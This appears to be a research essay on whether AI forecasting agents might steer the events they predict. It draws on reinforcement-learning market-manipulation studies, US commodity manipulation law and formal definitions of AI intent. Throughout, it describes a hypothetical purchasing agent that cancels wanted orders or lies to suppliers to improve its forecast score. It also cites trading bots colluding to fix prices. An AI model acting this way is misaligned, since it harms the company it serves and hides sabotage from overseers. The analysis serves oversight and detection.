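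Averaged over nine securities, the program made about $533 a day when it couldn't post and $803 when it could, about 50% more. Byrd concludes that it learned to set the mood of its posts to its own advantage. The evidence is suggestive at best. Profits varied so much between trials that, if the trials were independent, the difference of $270 would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The program that followed the posts lost only slightly more, about $20 a day instead of $17. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of market data that the first program had trained on, so they don't show that the strategy would work on another day.

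**How noise affects learning.** In a noisy market, a learner may not be able to tell that its influence on the price is profitable. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) varied the amount of random price movement in a simulated market. In their model, many small purchases raise the price more than one large sale lowers it, so a trader can profit by buying gradually and selling everything at the end. They trained their program on 500 simulated sessions and tested it on 1,000 more.

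With low or moderate random movement, the program made a small but statistically significant profit (p = 0.001 and p = 0.01). A more traditional method, which started with the correct equations and estimated their parameters from 500 sample orders, lost money. When Tsaknaki and colleagues based the level of random movement on Microsoft's share price, the program's profit was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.4). A strategy they had calculated with full knowledge of the market also made a profit indistinguishable from zero, so the test was too noisy at that level to show whether the program had learned anything.

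The study is weaker evidence that the program discovered manipulation on its own. At each step, the training reward was the price times the number of shares bought, minus a cost for large orders, so the program earned reward by buying even if its purchases didn't affect the price. It learned to buy for twenty steps and then sold everything on the last one, as the rules required. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the price term, the direction of its trades reversed too. In this market, buying then selling and selling then buying both make money if the trades are small, so the program could have arrived at a profitable manipulation without learning why it was profitable.

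Forecasting is also noisy, because each question resolves only once. Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of delivery, then raises the chance to 80% by chasing the supplier. Its average Brier score improves by only 0.04, while individual scores differ by 0.40 depending on whether the order arrives. The agent would need about 150 orders with the extra effort and 150 without it before the improvement was twice its standard error. If it instead cancels the order and reports 0%, it gets a perfect score every time. An agent that learned only by trial and error would probably discover this sabotage long before it discovered the benefit of helping.

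### Rewarding accuracy instead of profit

Hudson's own experiment is closer to the forecasting case because it rewards an adviser for the accuracy of forecasts that inform a decision. Hudson explains the incentive with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to purchasing. A manager asks the agent how likely two suppliers are to deliver on time, and will choose the one with the higher probability. The true chances are 50% for the first supplier and 25% for the second. If the agent is honest, the manager chooses the first supplier, and the agent's average Brier score is 0.25. If the agent says the first supplier has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second, whose likely failure is easier to predict, and the average score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored, because the manager doesn't find out whether the first supplier would have delivered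 on time.

Hudson trained neural networks on an artificial version of this problem with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The networks became increasingly accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The distortion reinforced itself because training pushed a network to keep the decision-maker away from actions it forecast poorly, which left less pressure to correct those forecasts. Hudson then continued training networks that had learned this behaviour, without any reward for influence. The behaviour weakened, but less than under another training method Hudson tested.

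So rewarding accuracy alone can teach a network to steer. However, Hudson's training procedure calculated exactly how each change in a forecast would change the decision, and adjusted the network accordingly. A deployed model would have to work this out from experience or reasoning. The experiment shows what a network learns when training gives it credit for its influence, which ordinary training might not do.

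Mizuta's and Byrd's small programs began with random or nearly random actions and found manipulation by trial and error, in Mizuta's case over millions of trials. A large language model has already learned that cancelling an order prevents a delivery, so it may need very few trials to find the same strategy. But developers usually train these models to follow instructions and avoid deception, which may make them less likely to try it. The experiments above don't show which effect is stronger, because none gave a language model both a reward for accurate forecasts and a realistic way to change the events it was forecasting.

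None of these studies shows a deployed forecaster steering a real event. Most current forecasting bots have little opportunity to do so, but an agent that forecasts its own company's deliveries, sales or deadlines could steer them without its owners noticing. A purchasing agent that cancelled one doubtful order in twenty would look slightly better at forecasting, and each cancellation might have a plausible business reason.

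## How does the law separate manipulation from lawful trading?

The US Commodity Exchange Act makes it illegal to manipulate the price of a commodity but does not define manipulation. *Manipulation Law Under the Commodity Exchange Act* (Marcus and Kneller, 2019) quotes William Clayton, a cotton trader who complained to the US Senate in 1928 that people applied the word to anything the market did that they disliked. Regulators and courts have since settled on a narrower meaning, which depends on whether the price was artificial and whether the trader intended to make it so.

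### The four-part test

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now, and several related products. In a 1982 decision called *Indiana Farm Bureau*, it set out a test for price manipulation that US courts have used ever since. The accuser must prove four things:

1. The trader had the ability to influence the market price.
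2. The price was artificial, meaning that it did not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand.
3. The trader caused the artificial price.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

Specific intent means that the trader acted in order to produce an artificial price. Carelessness about the effect is not enough. The commission required specific intent because, without a clear standard, a regulator could look back at any trade that moved a price and call it manipulation.

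Attempted manipulation is also illegal, even if it fails. The regulator has to prove only the intent to manipulate and some act that furthered it, whether or not the price moved. By the same reasoning, a company could fault its purchasing agent for trying to cancel an order to protect a forecast, even if a safeguard blocked the cancellation.

In *Calle Gracey v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*, usually known as *Amaranth*, Judge Livingston (2013) restated the four parts for the federal appeals court in New York. The case arose from the 2006 collapse of Amaranth, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on natural gas. Other gas traders accused the fund of manipulation and its broker of helping. The appeal concerned only the broker, which won. To decide the appeal, the court took the traders' account of the facts as true.

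According to that account, Amaranth exploited a link between a gas future and a swap on a different exchange. The future's final price was an average of the trades in its last half hour, and the swap paid out according to that price. On the last trading day of the March 2006 future, Amaranth acquired more than 3,000 of the futures and then sold them in the final half hour. The price fell by 29 cents, and the fund's bets on a lower price gained over $29 million. A one-cent move on 10,000 contracts is worth $1 million, so those bets must have been equivalent to about 10,000 contracts, roughly three times the number Amaranth sold to push the price down. Investigators later found that its traders had talked about "smashing" the final price and had told brokers to hold back their sales until the final minutes.

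The purchasing agent's score on its submitted forecast corresponds to the swap, and its valve order corresponds to the future.

The gas traders also complained of a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Amaranth had bet that the gap between winter and summer gas prices would widen, and its positions were so large that its own trading kept the gap wide. The trial court found that the last-minute sales were enough to suggest manipulative intent, but the large positions were not. Although both had moved prices in the fund's favour, a trader who expects a price to rise has an ordinary reason to buy. It is hard to see why anyone would build up thousands of contracts and sell them in the half hour that fixes the payout on a larger bet, except to move the price.

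### The fraud-based route

Congress widened the CFTC's powers after the 2008 financial crisis. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) introduced two rules. Rule 180.2 keeps the four-part test. Rule 180.1, which the agency modelled on a long-standing rule for the stock market, prohibits fraud and fraud-based manipulation. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition Against Manipulation* lists both as in force in July 2026.

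Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC does not have to show that a price was artificial, or even that the market moved. It does not have to prove intent either, because recklessness is enough. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that the person can hardly have been unaware of what they were doing. But the CFTC must still show some deception. In *CFTC v. Kraft* (2015), a federal court in Illinois held that a claim under the rule must allege fraud. The rule does not cover honest mistakes or simple negligence, nor does it cover staying silent about what one knows of the market, unless an existing duty requires disclosure. The statute behind the rule also bans false crop or market reports that tend to affect a price.

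This route is easier to apply to the purchasing agent than the four-part test is. The agent deceives someone if it tells a warehouse clerk that missing valves came in through another door, or tells a supplier it is 100% sure of delivery when it believes the chance is 90%. An overseer can condemn both statements without working out what should have happened to the valves. But an agent that sends the supplier an accurate notice of cancellation deceives nobody, unless it also gives the company a false reason, so a rule against fraud could miss the easiest form of sabotage.

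The CFTC has sometimes read Rule 180.1 more broadly. In a 2013 settlement with JPMorgan, it treated a very large volume of trading in a short time as a manipulative device. The settlement shows how the CFTC interprets the law, but no judge has tested that interpretation.

### *CFTC v. Wilson*

The case that best shows what "artificial" means involved DRW Investments, a trading firm founded by Donald Wilson, which openly wanted a price to rise. In August and September 2010, DRW built up a position with a face value of more than $300 million in the IDEX USD Three-Month Interest Rate Swap Future. *District Court Rules That Where Bids Have an Underlying Legitimate Economic Rationale* (Liman, Hou and colleagues, 2018) gives a detailed account of what followed.

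In an interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. DRW held the side that gains when rates rise. Most such swaps were private deals, but this version had a clearinghouse, a company that stands between buyers and sellers and moves money each day from the losing side to the winning side. The daily payments favored DRW's side because it received cash when rates were high and could reinvest it at those rates, and paid out cash only when rates were low and borrowing was cheap. Some clearinghouses adjusted their payments to cancel this advantage, but this one did not. DRW concluded that the contract was worth considerably more than an ordinary swap, but it had bought its position at rates only two or three hundredths of a percentage point above those on ordinary swaps.

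The clearinghouse set each day's settlement price mainly from the midpoint of the bids and offers in the last 15 minutes of trading, whether or not anyone traded. If there were no bids or offers, it could use the prices of ordinary swaps instead. A high enough bid from DRW would therefore raise the settlement price and the payments DRW received on contracts it already held. Between January 24 and August 12, 2011, DRW made 2,895 bids, 61% of them in the last 15 minutes. The clearinghouse used 1,024 of them in its calculations. None led to a completed trade.

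On February 2 the brokerage MF Global agreed to trade on one of DRW's bids, at well above the going rate for ordinary swaps, but the clearinghouse could not process the deal that day and MF Global backed out the next. DRW tried to make the exchange enforce the trade, then accepted $850,000 to settle the dispute. The clearinghouse investigated, received a paper from DRW explaining its valuation, and let the bidding continue. Jefferies, a bank on the other side of DRW's position, asked the clearinghouse to disregard the bids and then complained to the CFTC, but neither did what it asked. In August DRW closed out its position at or near the settlement prices, and Jefferies later conceded that those prices were in line with its own experts' valuations.

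The CFTC sued DRW in 2013. It did not allege deception, and DRW did not deny that it had meant to influence the price, so the dispute was about whether the price was artificial. Clifford Chance's *U.S. Court Affirms Economic Realism and Rejects CFTC Bid* (2018) traces the agency's argument to a shortened version of the four-part test in a 1987 decision called *Cox*, whose intent requirement mentions only influencing prices, not making them artificial. Five exchanges, clearinghouses and trade associations objected that such a rule would punish traders even for making prices more accurate. In 2016 the court ruled that the CFTC had to prove an intent to cause artificial prices.

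The CFTC therefore needed evidence at trial that the price was artificial. Its expert argued that the bids were illegitimate because DRW was the only bidder, which the judge, Richard Sullivan, called "absurd". The CFTC then argued instead that any price DRW's bids had influenced was artificial because DRW had intended the influence. Sullivan rejected this as circular in November 2018. The argument used the trader's intent to prove that the price was artificial, which made the requirement of an artificial price redundant. It would also have stopped anyone who already held a contract from bidding for more, since every new bid can affect the value of what the bidder holds. An equivalent rule would forbid the purchasing agent from ever chasing a supplier after forecasting a delivery.

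### Why the missing valuation mattered

The CFTC could show that DRW's bids had raised the settlement price, but it offered no credible evidence of the contract's fair value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price based on ordinary swaps was 100 and DRW's bids raised it to 103. If the fair value was 101, DRW pushed the price too high. If it was 105, the same bids made the price more accurate. The bidding record is identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an estimate of fair value.

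The gap also weakened the case on intent. A trader who thinks a contract is worth 105 is not trying to create an artificial price by bidding 103. Sullivan found that DRW believed its bids were below the true value and had presented persuasive evidence that they were. He also found no evidence that DRW had made a bid it expected to lose money on or had broken an exchange rule, and no credible evidence that it had made a bid it thought nobody could accept or had scared other traders away.

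Regulators can sometimes prove that a price was artificial without a valuation. The CFTC's 2011 release cites the trader DiPlacido, who passed over better available prices to influence a settlement price. The agency argued that such conduct was likely to produce an artificial price, so proving one might not take much economic analysis. There was no such evidence in DRW's bids, because the firm stood to profit if anyone accepted them.

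*Wilson* is one trial court's decision, and other courts need not follow it. The CFTC announced in February 2019 that it would not appeal, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling That It Failed To Prove Artificiality* (2019). Liman and colleagues expected the agency to try other provisions, including Rule 180.1 and a separate ban on disorderly trading in the closing period. They also thought a sound business reason might not protect a trader who broke an exchange's rules or drove other participants away.

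### What would an artificial outcome be?

Three parts of the test have obvious counterparts for an AI agent. An overseer can ask whether the purchasing agent's permissions let it influence a delivery, whether its actions caused what happened, and whether it meant to improve its score. The requirement of an artificial price is harder to translate. An artificial outcome would presumably be one that differs from what should have happened, and an overseer might use at least three baselines to decide what should have happened.

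Each baseline is what would have happened if one thing had been different. In the no-forecast baseline, the agent submits its forecast for scoring but nobody else sees it. In the no-action baseline, the agent makes its forecast and then leaves the order alone. In the no-score baseline, the agent has the same job, information and permissions, but nobody scores its forecasts. The table applies these baselines to five versions of the valve order. In each version, what the agent said or did changed the outcome of the delivery, and we assume the unscored agent would forecast honestly and do its job.

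| What happened | Differs from no forecast? | Differs from no action? | Differs from no score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forecasts 20%, and the manager reads this and phones the supplier | Yes | No | No |
| The agent forecasts 70% and chases the supplier, as its job requires | No | Yes | No |
| The agent cancels the order because the customer has withdrawn | No | Yes | No |
| The agent forecasts 20% and cancels an order the company still wants | No | Yes | Yes |
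| The agent tells the supplier 100% when the honest forecast is 83.3% | Yes | No | Yes |

The no-forecast baseline wrongly flags the timely warning in the first row. It also misses the sabotage in the fourth row, because the agent would have cancelled the order whether or not anyone had read its forecast. The no-action baseline catches that sabotage but also flags everything else the agent does that affects an order, including the work the company bought it for. Two oil industry groups proposed something similar to the CFTC in 2011. They wanted to require proof that a trader had acted deceptively and that the trader's conduct had moved the market materially away from where it would otherwise have been. The deception requirement would have spared honest traders. Without it, the test would cover anyone who made a large trade.

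Only the no-score baseline separates the last two rows from the rest. It also better measures the score's influence. Suppose the valves have a 50% chance of arriving if the agent does nothing. An unscored agent would send reminders, raising the chance to 70%. The scored agent has forecast 70%, and it sends the same reminders but also books express freight, raising the chance to 85%. Compared with the no-action baseline, the agent raised the chance by 35 percentage points, but only 15 of those are due to the score.

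The closest legal parallel is *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a stock-market case in which a federal court in New York held that an open-market trade counts as manipulation only if the trader would not have made it without the intent to manipulate. If the trader would have bought the shares anyway as an investment, the purchase does not affect the price artificially, even if the trader also hoped to move it. By the same reasoning, an agent that would have followed up with the supplier regardless of its score would not be manipulating the outcome.

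The court in *Masri* chose this test because it was wary of punishing legal trades for intent alone. The CFTC has been stricter. Skadden (2018) points to several large settlements in which the agency treated trading meant to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation, even though the trades also hedged a risk. A company could adopt the stricter rule for its agents, but it would then have to penalize an agent for doing its job whenever the agent also meant to improve its score.

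The no-score baseline is also the hardest to observe. A company knows who received a forecast and can read a log of the agent's emails and orders, but neither shows what an unscored agent would have done. The company could run a copy of the agent and tell it that nobody is scoring its forecasts. If the agent learned in training to cancel doubtful orders, though, the copy may keep cancelling them, and the comparison will show no difference. Comparing the agent with a model that never trained on forecasting scores would avoid this problem, but that model might make different decisions just because it is worse at predicting deliveries.

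### Prices have a function that most events lack

Even a perfect estimate of the no-score baseline would show only that the score had changed the outcome, not that the change was for the worse. If express freight cost little and the company badly needed the valves, it might be glad that the score made its agent work harder.

The purpose of a market price helps to determine whether it is artificial. *Cargill, Incorporated v. Hardin* (vLex), a 1971 appeals court ruling on wheat futures, explains that futures trading lets farmers spread the sale of a harvest over many months. A farmer deciding whether to store grain until spring can look at the price for spring delivery. If a manipulator has pushed that price up, the farmer may store grain that people needed in winter. The price is supposed to reflect supply and demand, and it is artificial to the extent that it does not.

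A delivery of valves has no comparable function. Whether or not the valves arrive on Friday, the result does not misrepresent some underlying quantity. The same is true of most things people forecast, such as whether a company will open a factory or a minister will resign. A few events do resemble prices. A football match, for example, is supposed to show which team plays better, so people call a fixed match a sham. But a delivery has no true probability, independent of what the people and agents involved decide to do, that an overseer could use in place of fair value.

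The contrast is limited, because fair value can also be hard to determine. DRW's bids were part of the demand for the contract, and the parties disagreed about its worth because they had different views on how to value the daily payments. But they agreed on what kind of evidence mattered. They could compare the contract with ordinary swaps, calculate the benefit of reinvesting the cash, and look at what other firms paid.

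An agent's assigned task can supply the missing standard. Suppose the company has asked for the valves by Friday and will pay up to $400 to speed them up. Cancelling the order while the company still wants it is a distortion, because it defeats the purpose of the task. Sending reminders serves that purpose. The agent's instructions also allow it to spend $300 on express freight, but not $3,000. An overseer can estimate what the order was worth to the company, which is roughly the evidence the CFTC lacked in *Wilson*. The overseer should judge the agent by what it knew when it acted. For example, if a cancellation made sense given the information available on Wednesday, it should not count against the agent that the company changed its mind on Thursday.

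In 2011, the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, proposed that the CFTC define manipulation similarly, as trades that make no economic sense by themselves and that the trader uses to move a price and profit elsewhere. Amaranth's last-minute sales fit this definition, but DRW's bids did not. The CFTC declined to adopt the definition and preferred to weigh all the circumstances of each case. For the purchasing agent, the corresponding sign of steering is an action that makes no sense as purchasing but improves the score.

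Companies rarely define a job so precisely, though. An agent told to manage valve orders sensibly can easily cancel a doubtful order and give a respectable reason. It might also choose, from two equally good suppliers, the one whose deliveries are easier to forecast. That is steering, because the agent chose for the sake of its score, but the task gives the company no reason to object. The choice would harm the company only if the agent kept making it and the company gradually lost suppliers it might later need.

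The task also reflects only the interests of whoever set it. An agent that bullies a small supplier into delivering on time may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Price manipulation law protects everyone who relies on the price, including people who have never dealt with the manipulator. A company's instructions to its agent don't give outsiders that protection.

When an AI's only task is to forecast, any other action it takes on the event falls outside the job, so a cancelled order is easy to condemn. Influence through the forecast itself is harder to judge. In the bank-run example, instructing the newspaper's AI to be accurate doesn't settle whether it should publish 10% or 90%, since either would prove accurate. The newspaper would have to decide that in advance, for instance by telling the AI to publish the accurate forecast that leaves the bank safest, or to publish nothing when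 more than one forecast would prove accurate.

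## Can a trained system have the intent that manipulation law requires?

In a US price manipulation case, the accuser must prove that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price. Courts developed this requirement for people. If the purchasing agent forecasts a late delivery and then cancels the order, nobody at the company may ever have thought about that order, and it is unclear whether the agent can intend anything. Some lawyers and researchers look for intent in the people who built or used the system. Others attribute intent to the system, based on how its behaviour changes with circumstances. A third group would drop the requirement and judge conduct by its effects.

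### Degrees of intent

Criminal law ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have adapted. Under the code, people act purposely if they consciously aim to cause a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence ranks below these and covers people who overlook a risk they should have noticed.

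Suppose three human purchasing managers have each bet a colleague that some valves will arrive late, and each then cancels the order. Ann cancels it to win the bet. Ben cancels it because the customer has withdrawn, though he knows he will also win his bet. Carol cancels a batch of old orders without checking them, aware that the valves may be among them. The order book shows the same cancellation in each case, but only Ann's purpose was to win the bet by preventing the delivery. She would violate a rule modelled on the four-part test for price manipulation, and the other two would not. Recklessness is enough under the fraud-based rule, but that rule also requires deception, and Carol deceived nobody.

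Manipulation law relies on intent because the conduct itself is often ordinary. Traders routinely cancel orders as prices change, and a cancelled order is part of a spoof only if the trader meant to cancel it when placing it. Ashton points out that for offences like this, intent is part of the definition of the forbidden act. If a program places the orders and cannot intend anything, a prosecutor may be unable to show that any spoofing took place, however badly the orders misled other traders.

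A person who intends an end also intends the necessary means to it. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a trader who wants only money still intends the false price that produces it, and an agent that pursues only a good score intends the missed delivery that earns it. A person can also intend an unlikely result, as an assassin does when he shoots to kill from so far away that he will probably miss.

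Side effects are harder to classify. Ashton gives the example of someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber wants the money, but the passengers are virtually certain to die if the plan works. English courts can treat such a result as intended, even for murder. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it corresponds roughly to knowledge in the Model Penal Code. In the example of the cancelled valves, this standard would cover Ben, because he knew he would win his bet. A company that wants its agent to cancel unwanted orders therefore needs the narrower standard of purpose.

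### The people behind the system

If a manager tells the purchasing agent to cancel orders whenever this would improve its forecasting record, the manager is responsible, as they would be for harm done with any other tool. The case is harder when the manager asked only for accurate forecasts and sensible purchasing, and the agent learned to cancel orders on its own.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute that Ashton describes, a Singapore court had to look for the intent behind a trading program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange that briefly lost its market data. B2C2's programmer had set an extreme fallback price nine months earlier for the program to use in an empty market, and trades went through at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had knowingly profited from a mistake. The court reasoned that the program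 was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when writing it. Quoine lost the argument because the evidence did not show that the programmer had known that anyone accepting the fallback price would do so by mistake.

That approach works poorly for an agent that learned its behaviour. B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price, but the purchasing agent's developers chose a scoring rule and training data, and may never have considered cancellations. Accomplice law doesn't solve this problem, because a person can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime, and software currently cannot commit one. The problem also extends beyond manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) reports simulations in which AI trading agents formed price-fixing cartels without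 explicit instruction.

These questions now affect ordinary investors. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes Robinhood's new Agentic Trading platform, where an AI agent can read a news alert and place a trade in a customer's account. If such an agent manipulated a price, the customer, the broker and the model's developer could each truthfully say they had not planned the trade. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, examined this problem in a series of articles in June and July 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he argues that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and that agentic AI directly threatens this assumption. In another article in the series, described by Davis Polk, he adds that securities law depends on finding out who decided what, and why, but an agent can pursue an objective over long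 periods without a person directing each step.

An owner who did not intend any manipulation may still be at fault. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. A company might notice that its agent's pessimistic forecasts nearly always come true and that cancellations often follow them, yet choose not to look at the cancelled orders. Ashton argues that an accepted definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for such an owner to plead ignorance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also attribute intent to AI systems in a limited sense, but they insist that designers are still responsible for making the systems safe.

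### Ashton's legal definitions

Ashton's definitions are meant to apply to any kind of algorithm and to stay close to existing law. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions when it acts:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer whether the result occurs.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly.

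An aim is implicit if the agent had another option that it estimated was less likely to cause the result. Ashton includes implicit aims because courts can't observe a defendant's thoughts and have to infer aims from choices. For example, someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny having meant to hurt them.

Suppose the purchasing agent forecasts a 20% chance of delivery and then cancels an order that the company still wants. It could have left the order alone, it can read the receiving log, and it predicts that no valves will arrive if it cancels. Leaving the order alone would have made a missed delivery less likely, so by the implicit test the agent intended the missed delivery. By the same test, it also intended the better score, because leaving the order alone was less likely to produce it.

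But the implicit test gives the same result when the agent cancels because the customer has withdrawn. The agent could still have left the order alone, and that would still have been less likely to improve its score. Under this test, the aircraft bomber also directly intends the passengers' deaths, because not planting the bomb would have made them less likely. The test therefore doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. To separate steering from ordinary purchasing, an overseer needs evidence of an explicit aim, which is the hardest part to get.

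The third condition can also be hard to apply, because some learning programs make no explicit predictions about what their actions will cause. The program that learned apparent spoofing in Byrd's simulated market used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring but doesn't model how other traders will react. Ashton thinks such methods plan implicitly, since the rewards that follow an action feed back into its estimated value. Ashton doubts that a program intends the results of its actions early in training, when it is trying them to find out what they do.

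In one respect, an algorithm's intent is easier to investigate than a human defendant's. A judge in an English murder trial told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent. An investigator can, at least in principle, examine a program's internal estimates, and can also run the program again.

Ashton also defines ulterior intent as a present commitment to do something later if a certain situation arises. An agent that has stopped learning is in effect committed to a response to every situation it might meet. If it would cancel a wanted order whenever its forecast was 20% and the goods had not shipped by Thursday, it has had that ulterior intent since the company deployed it. The company could discover this in a simulation before the agent cancelled a real order. Ashton warns that punishing ulterior intent resembles punishing people for crimes they have not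 yet committed, but a company that finds this behaviour in its own software can correct it without punishing anyone.

An agent could also avoid meeting the definition's first condition by arranging to have only one option left when the harm occurs. For example, the purchasing agent might let the deadline for confirming an order pass, so that the supplier's system cancels it automatically. An overseer would have to look at the earlier moment, when the agent still had a choice.

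### Would the agent still act if the outcome were secured anyway?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent in a way that separates aims from side effects. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. She intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

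For the formal version, let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let U be whatever the agent is trying to maximize. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y secured].

Here E is the average value the agent expects, and "secured" means that Y turns out as it would have under π, even though the agent follows π′. To exclude side effects, no smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality. Ward and colleagues also limit Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice matters. If the lorry with the valves would have arrived on Friday anyway, the agent did not intentionally cause that delivery by emailing the supplier.

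Suppose the purchasing agent has forecast a 70% chance of delivery and then emails the supplier to speed up the valve delivery. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the email takes 3 units of effort and a goal it serves is worth 4 units. The table compares an agent that values only its score, one that values only meeting the company's need for valves, and one that values both at 4 units each.

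| What is secured without the email | Does an agent that values only its score send it? | Does an agent that values only the company's need? | Does an agent that values both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The delivery | No | No | No |
| The score | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company's need | Yes | No | Yes |
| The score and the company's need | No | No | No |

An agent's motive shows in whether it keeps emailing when only its score is secured, for example because the company has already promised it the score that a delivery would earn. The agent that values only its score then has no reason to write, but the one that values the company's need still writes because the company still needs the valves. Securing the delivery itself would not distinguish the agents, because all three intended the valves to arrive and all three stop emailing once the arrival is certain.

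The agent with both motives is harder to judge. When only its score is secured, sending the email is worth 5 units (4 + 4 − 3) and not sending it is worth 4, so it sends the email. It stops only when both goals are secured, so under the definition it intends both. It would still pass the test in *SEC v. Masri*, because it would have sent the email even without the manipulative motive. If sending the email subtracted 5 units instead of 3, neither motive would be enough alone, and the agent would fail that test too. An overseer using this definition still has to decide how to treat mixed motives.

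Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something it is trying to maximize. The same two conditions determine whether the agent has an incentive to control the outcome. Analysing the scoring rule can therefore show which outcomes a score-maximizing agent could intend to influence, but not whether a particular trained agent intends to influence them. Carroll and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because it had too little data or training, and they describe a system as having intent when it reliably acts on an incentive.

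### Tests on trained systems

An overseer usually can't observe what an agent is trying to maximize, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition of intent based only on behaviour. The overseer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its circumstances change, and switches policy only when it gains by switching.

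They applied the behavioural version to earlier experiments by other researchers with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so reaching the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. On the original levels, both would have seemed to be trying to get it. Similarly, a forecaster that would steer events can seem honest until it gains control over one.

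Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one example, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help.

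In another example, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". It pursued a means to its goal and dropped it once it was no longer needed, as an agent would if it chased a supplier only until the valves had shipped.

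These demonstrations compare individual answers, so they don't show how consistently GPT-4 behaved. Ward and colleagues also include an example in which the test seems to go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused when the user already had that knowledge.

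Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was mentioned. In both cases, the sentence that secured the outcome also changed something else. The same could happen with the purchasing agent. If an overseer tells it that its score on the valves is already settled, it may also infer that someone is examining its cancellations. An honest agent might then leave a doubtful order alone out of caution, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that it had been cancelling orders to raise its score.

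### Do these definitions assume too much coherence?

Both definitions suit an agent that has stable goals, predicts what its actions will cause and chooses accordingly. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit this description. A model may cancel an order in one run and keep it in the next, or change its decision because someone reworded the prompt. If the model has no consistent goal, the question of which goal the cancellation served may have no answer.

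The behavioural definition of intent can also be too broad. A thermostat switches the heating on but would leave it off if the room were certain to be warm anyway, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system fits the model of a rational agent. A court needs more than evidence that a system responds to its surroundings before it imposes a fine or a prison sentence.

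An overseer of AI agents can withdraw an agent's permission to cancel orders, retrain it or stop using its forecasts, whether or not it has a guilty mind. The overseer needs to know what causes the cancellations so that it can predict them and choose a remedy that works. Carroll and colleagues similarly define intent as a systematic pattern of behaviour that serves some objective, and they explicitly make no claim about a system's mind or moral status.

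An incentive can affect an agent's behavior even if the agent responds to it inconsistently. Suppose an agent cancels 30 of 200 doubtful orders when its forecasts are scored and 4 of 200 similar orders when they are not. A perfectly coherent agent facing identical orders would cancel all of them or none. This agent is erratic, but scoring still makes it much more likely to cancel an order, and the company has good reason to act on that.

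The search for a cause should also cover training, because an agent can steer out of habit. Suppose training rewarded cancellations because they improved the agent's score, and the agent now cancels every doubtful order, even when nobody is scoring it. Guaranteeing it a good score would not change its behaviour, so by Ward and colleagues' definition it does not intend to improve its score. It resembles the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. The company still loses valves because of how the developers scored the agent during training, so retraining might help even though removing the score now would not.

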